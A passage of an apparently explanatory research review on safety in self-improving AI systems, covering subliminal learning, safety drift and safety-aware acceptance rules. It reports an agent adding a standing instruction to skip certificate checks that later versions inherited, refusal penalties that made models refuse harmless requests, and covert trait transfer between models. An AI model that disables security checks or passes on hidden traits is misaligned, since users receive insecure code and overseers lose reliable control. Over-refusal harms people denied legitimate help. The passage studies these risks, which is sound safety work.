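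The usual explanation relies on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount d, and let J be the matrix that maps a small change in weights to the resulting change in outputs. The teacher's outputs, including the numbers, then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The dot product of this step with d is a positive multiple of |Jd|², which is never negative. Copying the numbers therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, and possibly towards its other behaviour. Training a model with a different internal layout on the same numbers would move its weights in a different direction.

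Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a more specific mechanism, in which the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction and the student learns a similar shift. When they removed that direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. The transfer depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. The student that mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt from its training did so only 12.9% of the time without it. An acceptance test that used a different prompt from the one used in training could miss most of such a trait.

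In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that preferences transferred from teacher to student in a small model when they trained all its weights. Transfer also occurred between models with different starting weights, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

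A self-improving system meets the main condition, because its versions descend from the same model. But if each successor starts from its predecessor's weights, it inherits the predecessor's traits directly, and d in the argument above is zero. Subliminal learning adds a risk when the teacher has a trait that is absent from the student's starting weights. For example, if a version has drifted and its developers train an earlier, safer version on its best work, the earlier version could pick up the drift even if they have filtered out anything harmful. The experiments with number lists involve a single transfer, mostly of a harmless preference, so they do not show how likely this is or whether a trait would grow over several generations.

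### Adding safety to the acceptance rule

The most direct remedy for drift is to measure safety and use the result to guide changes to the system. Liu and colleagues compared two ways of doing this during training. In the first, a separate model penalised unsafe answers, which slowed the loss of refusals but also reduced the gains in ability. Their own method finds the internal features that cause refusals, less than 2% of the total, and penalises changes to them. With this method, the refusal rate stayed above 95%, and ability rose about as much as without the penalty.

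However, the protected models also refused up to 18% of harmless requests. The paper gives the penalty strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and reports a refusal rate of only about 90% at 0.5, so it is unclear which setting produced the main results.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar trade-off when agents stored examples of refusals in memory, which largely prevented the rise in successful attacks but led the agents to complete fewer harmless tasks. In Shao and colleagues' test, safety training after self-training raised the safety score of one Absolute Zero model only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

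The acceptance rule can also include a safety check. Pu and colleagues describe ReSI, a system that accepts the candidate with the largest gain in safety, as long as it still helps with harmless requests and follows instructions nearly as well as the initial model. The four models tested went through one to three accepted rounds, too few to reveal slow drift.

Comparing candidates with the initial model is sensible, and it would be for safety too. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and loses 1% of that rate each round. On a test of 520 requests, the loss in one round is about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. After five rounds, the gap from the original is more than four standard errors. Comparing each candidate only with the incumbent could miss this decline, as with the Infinity Machine's noise band.

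The check also has to cover faults that don't lower the benchmark score. Pu and colleagues report an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which some of Hyperagents' tasks used untrustworthy security certificates. The meta agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of self-improvement on a clean benchmark.
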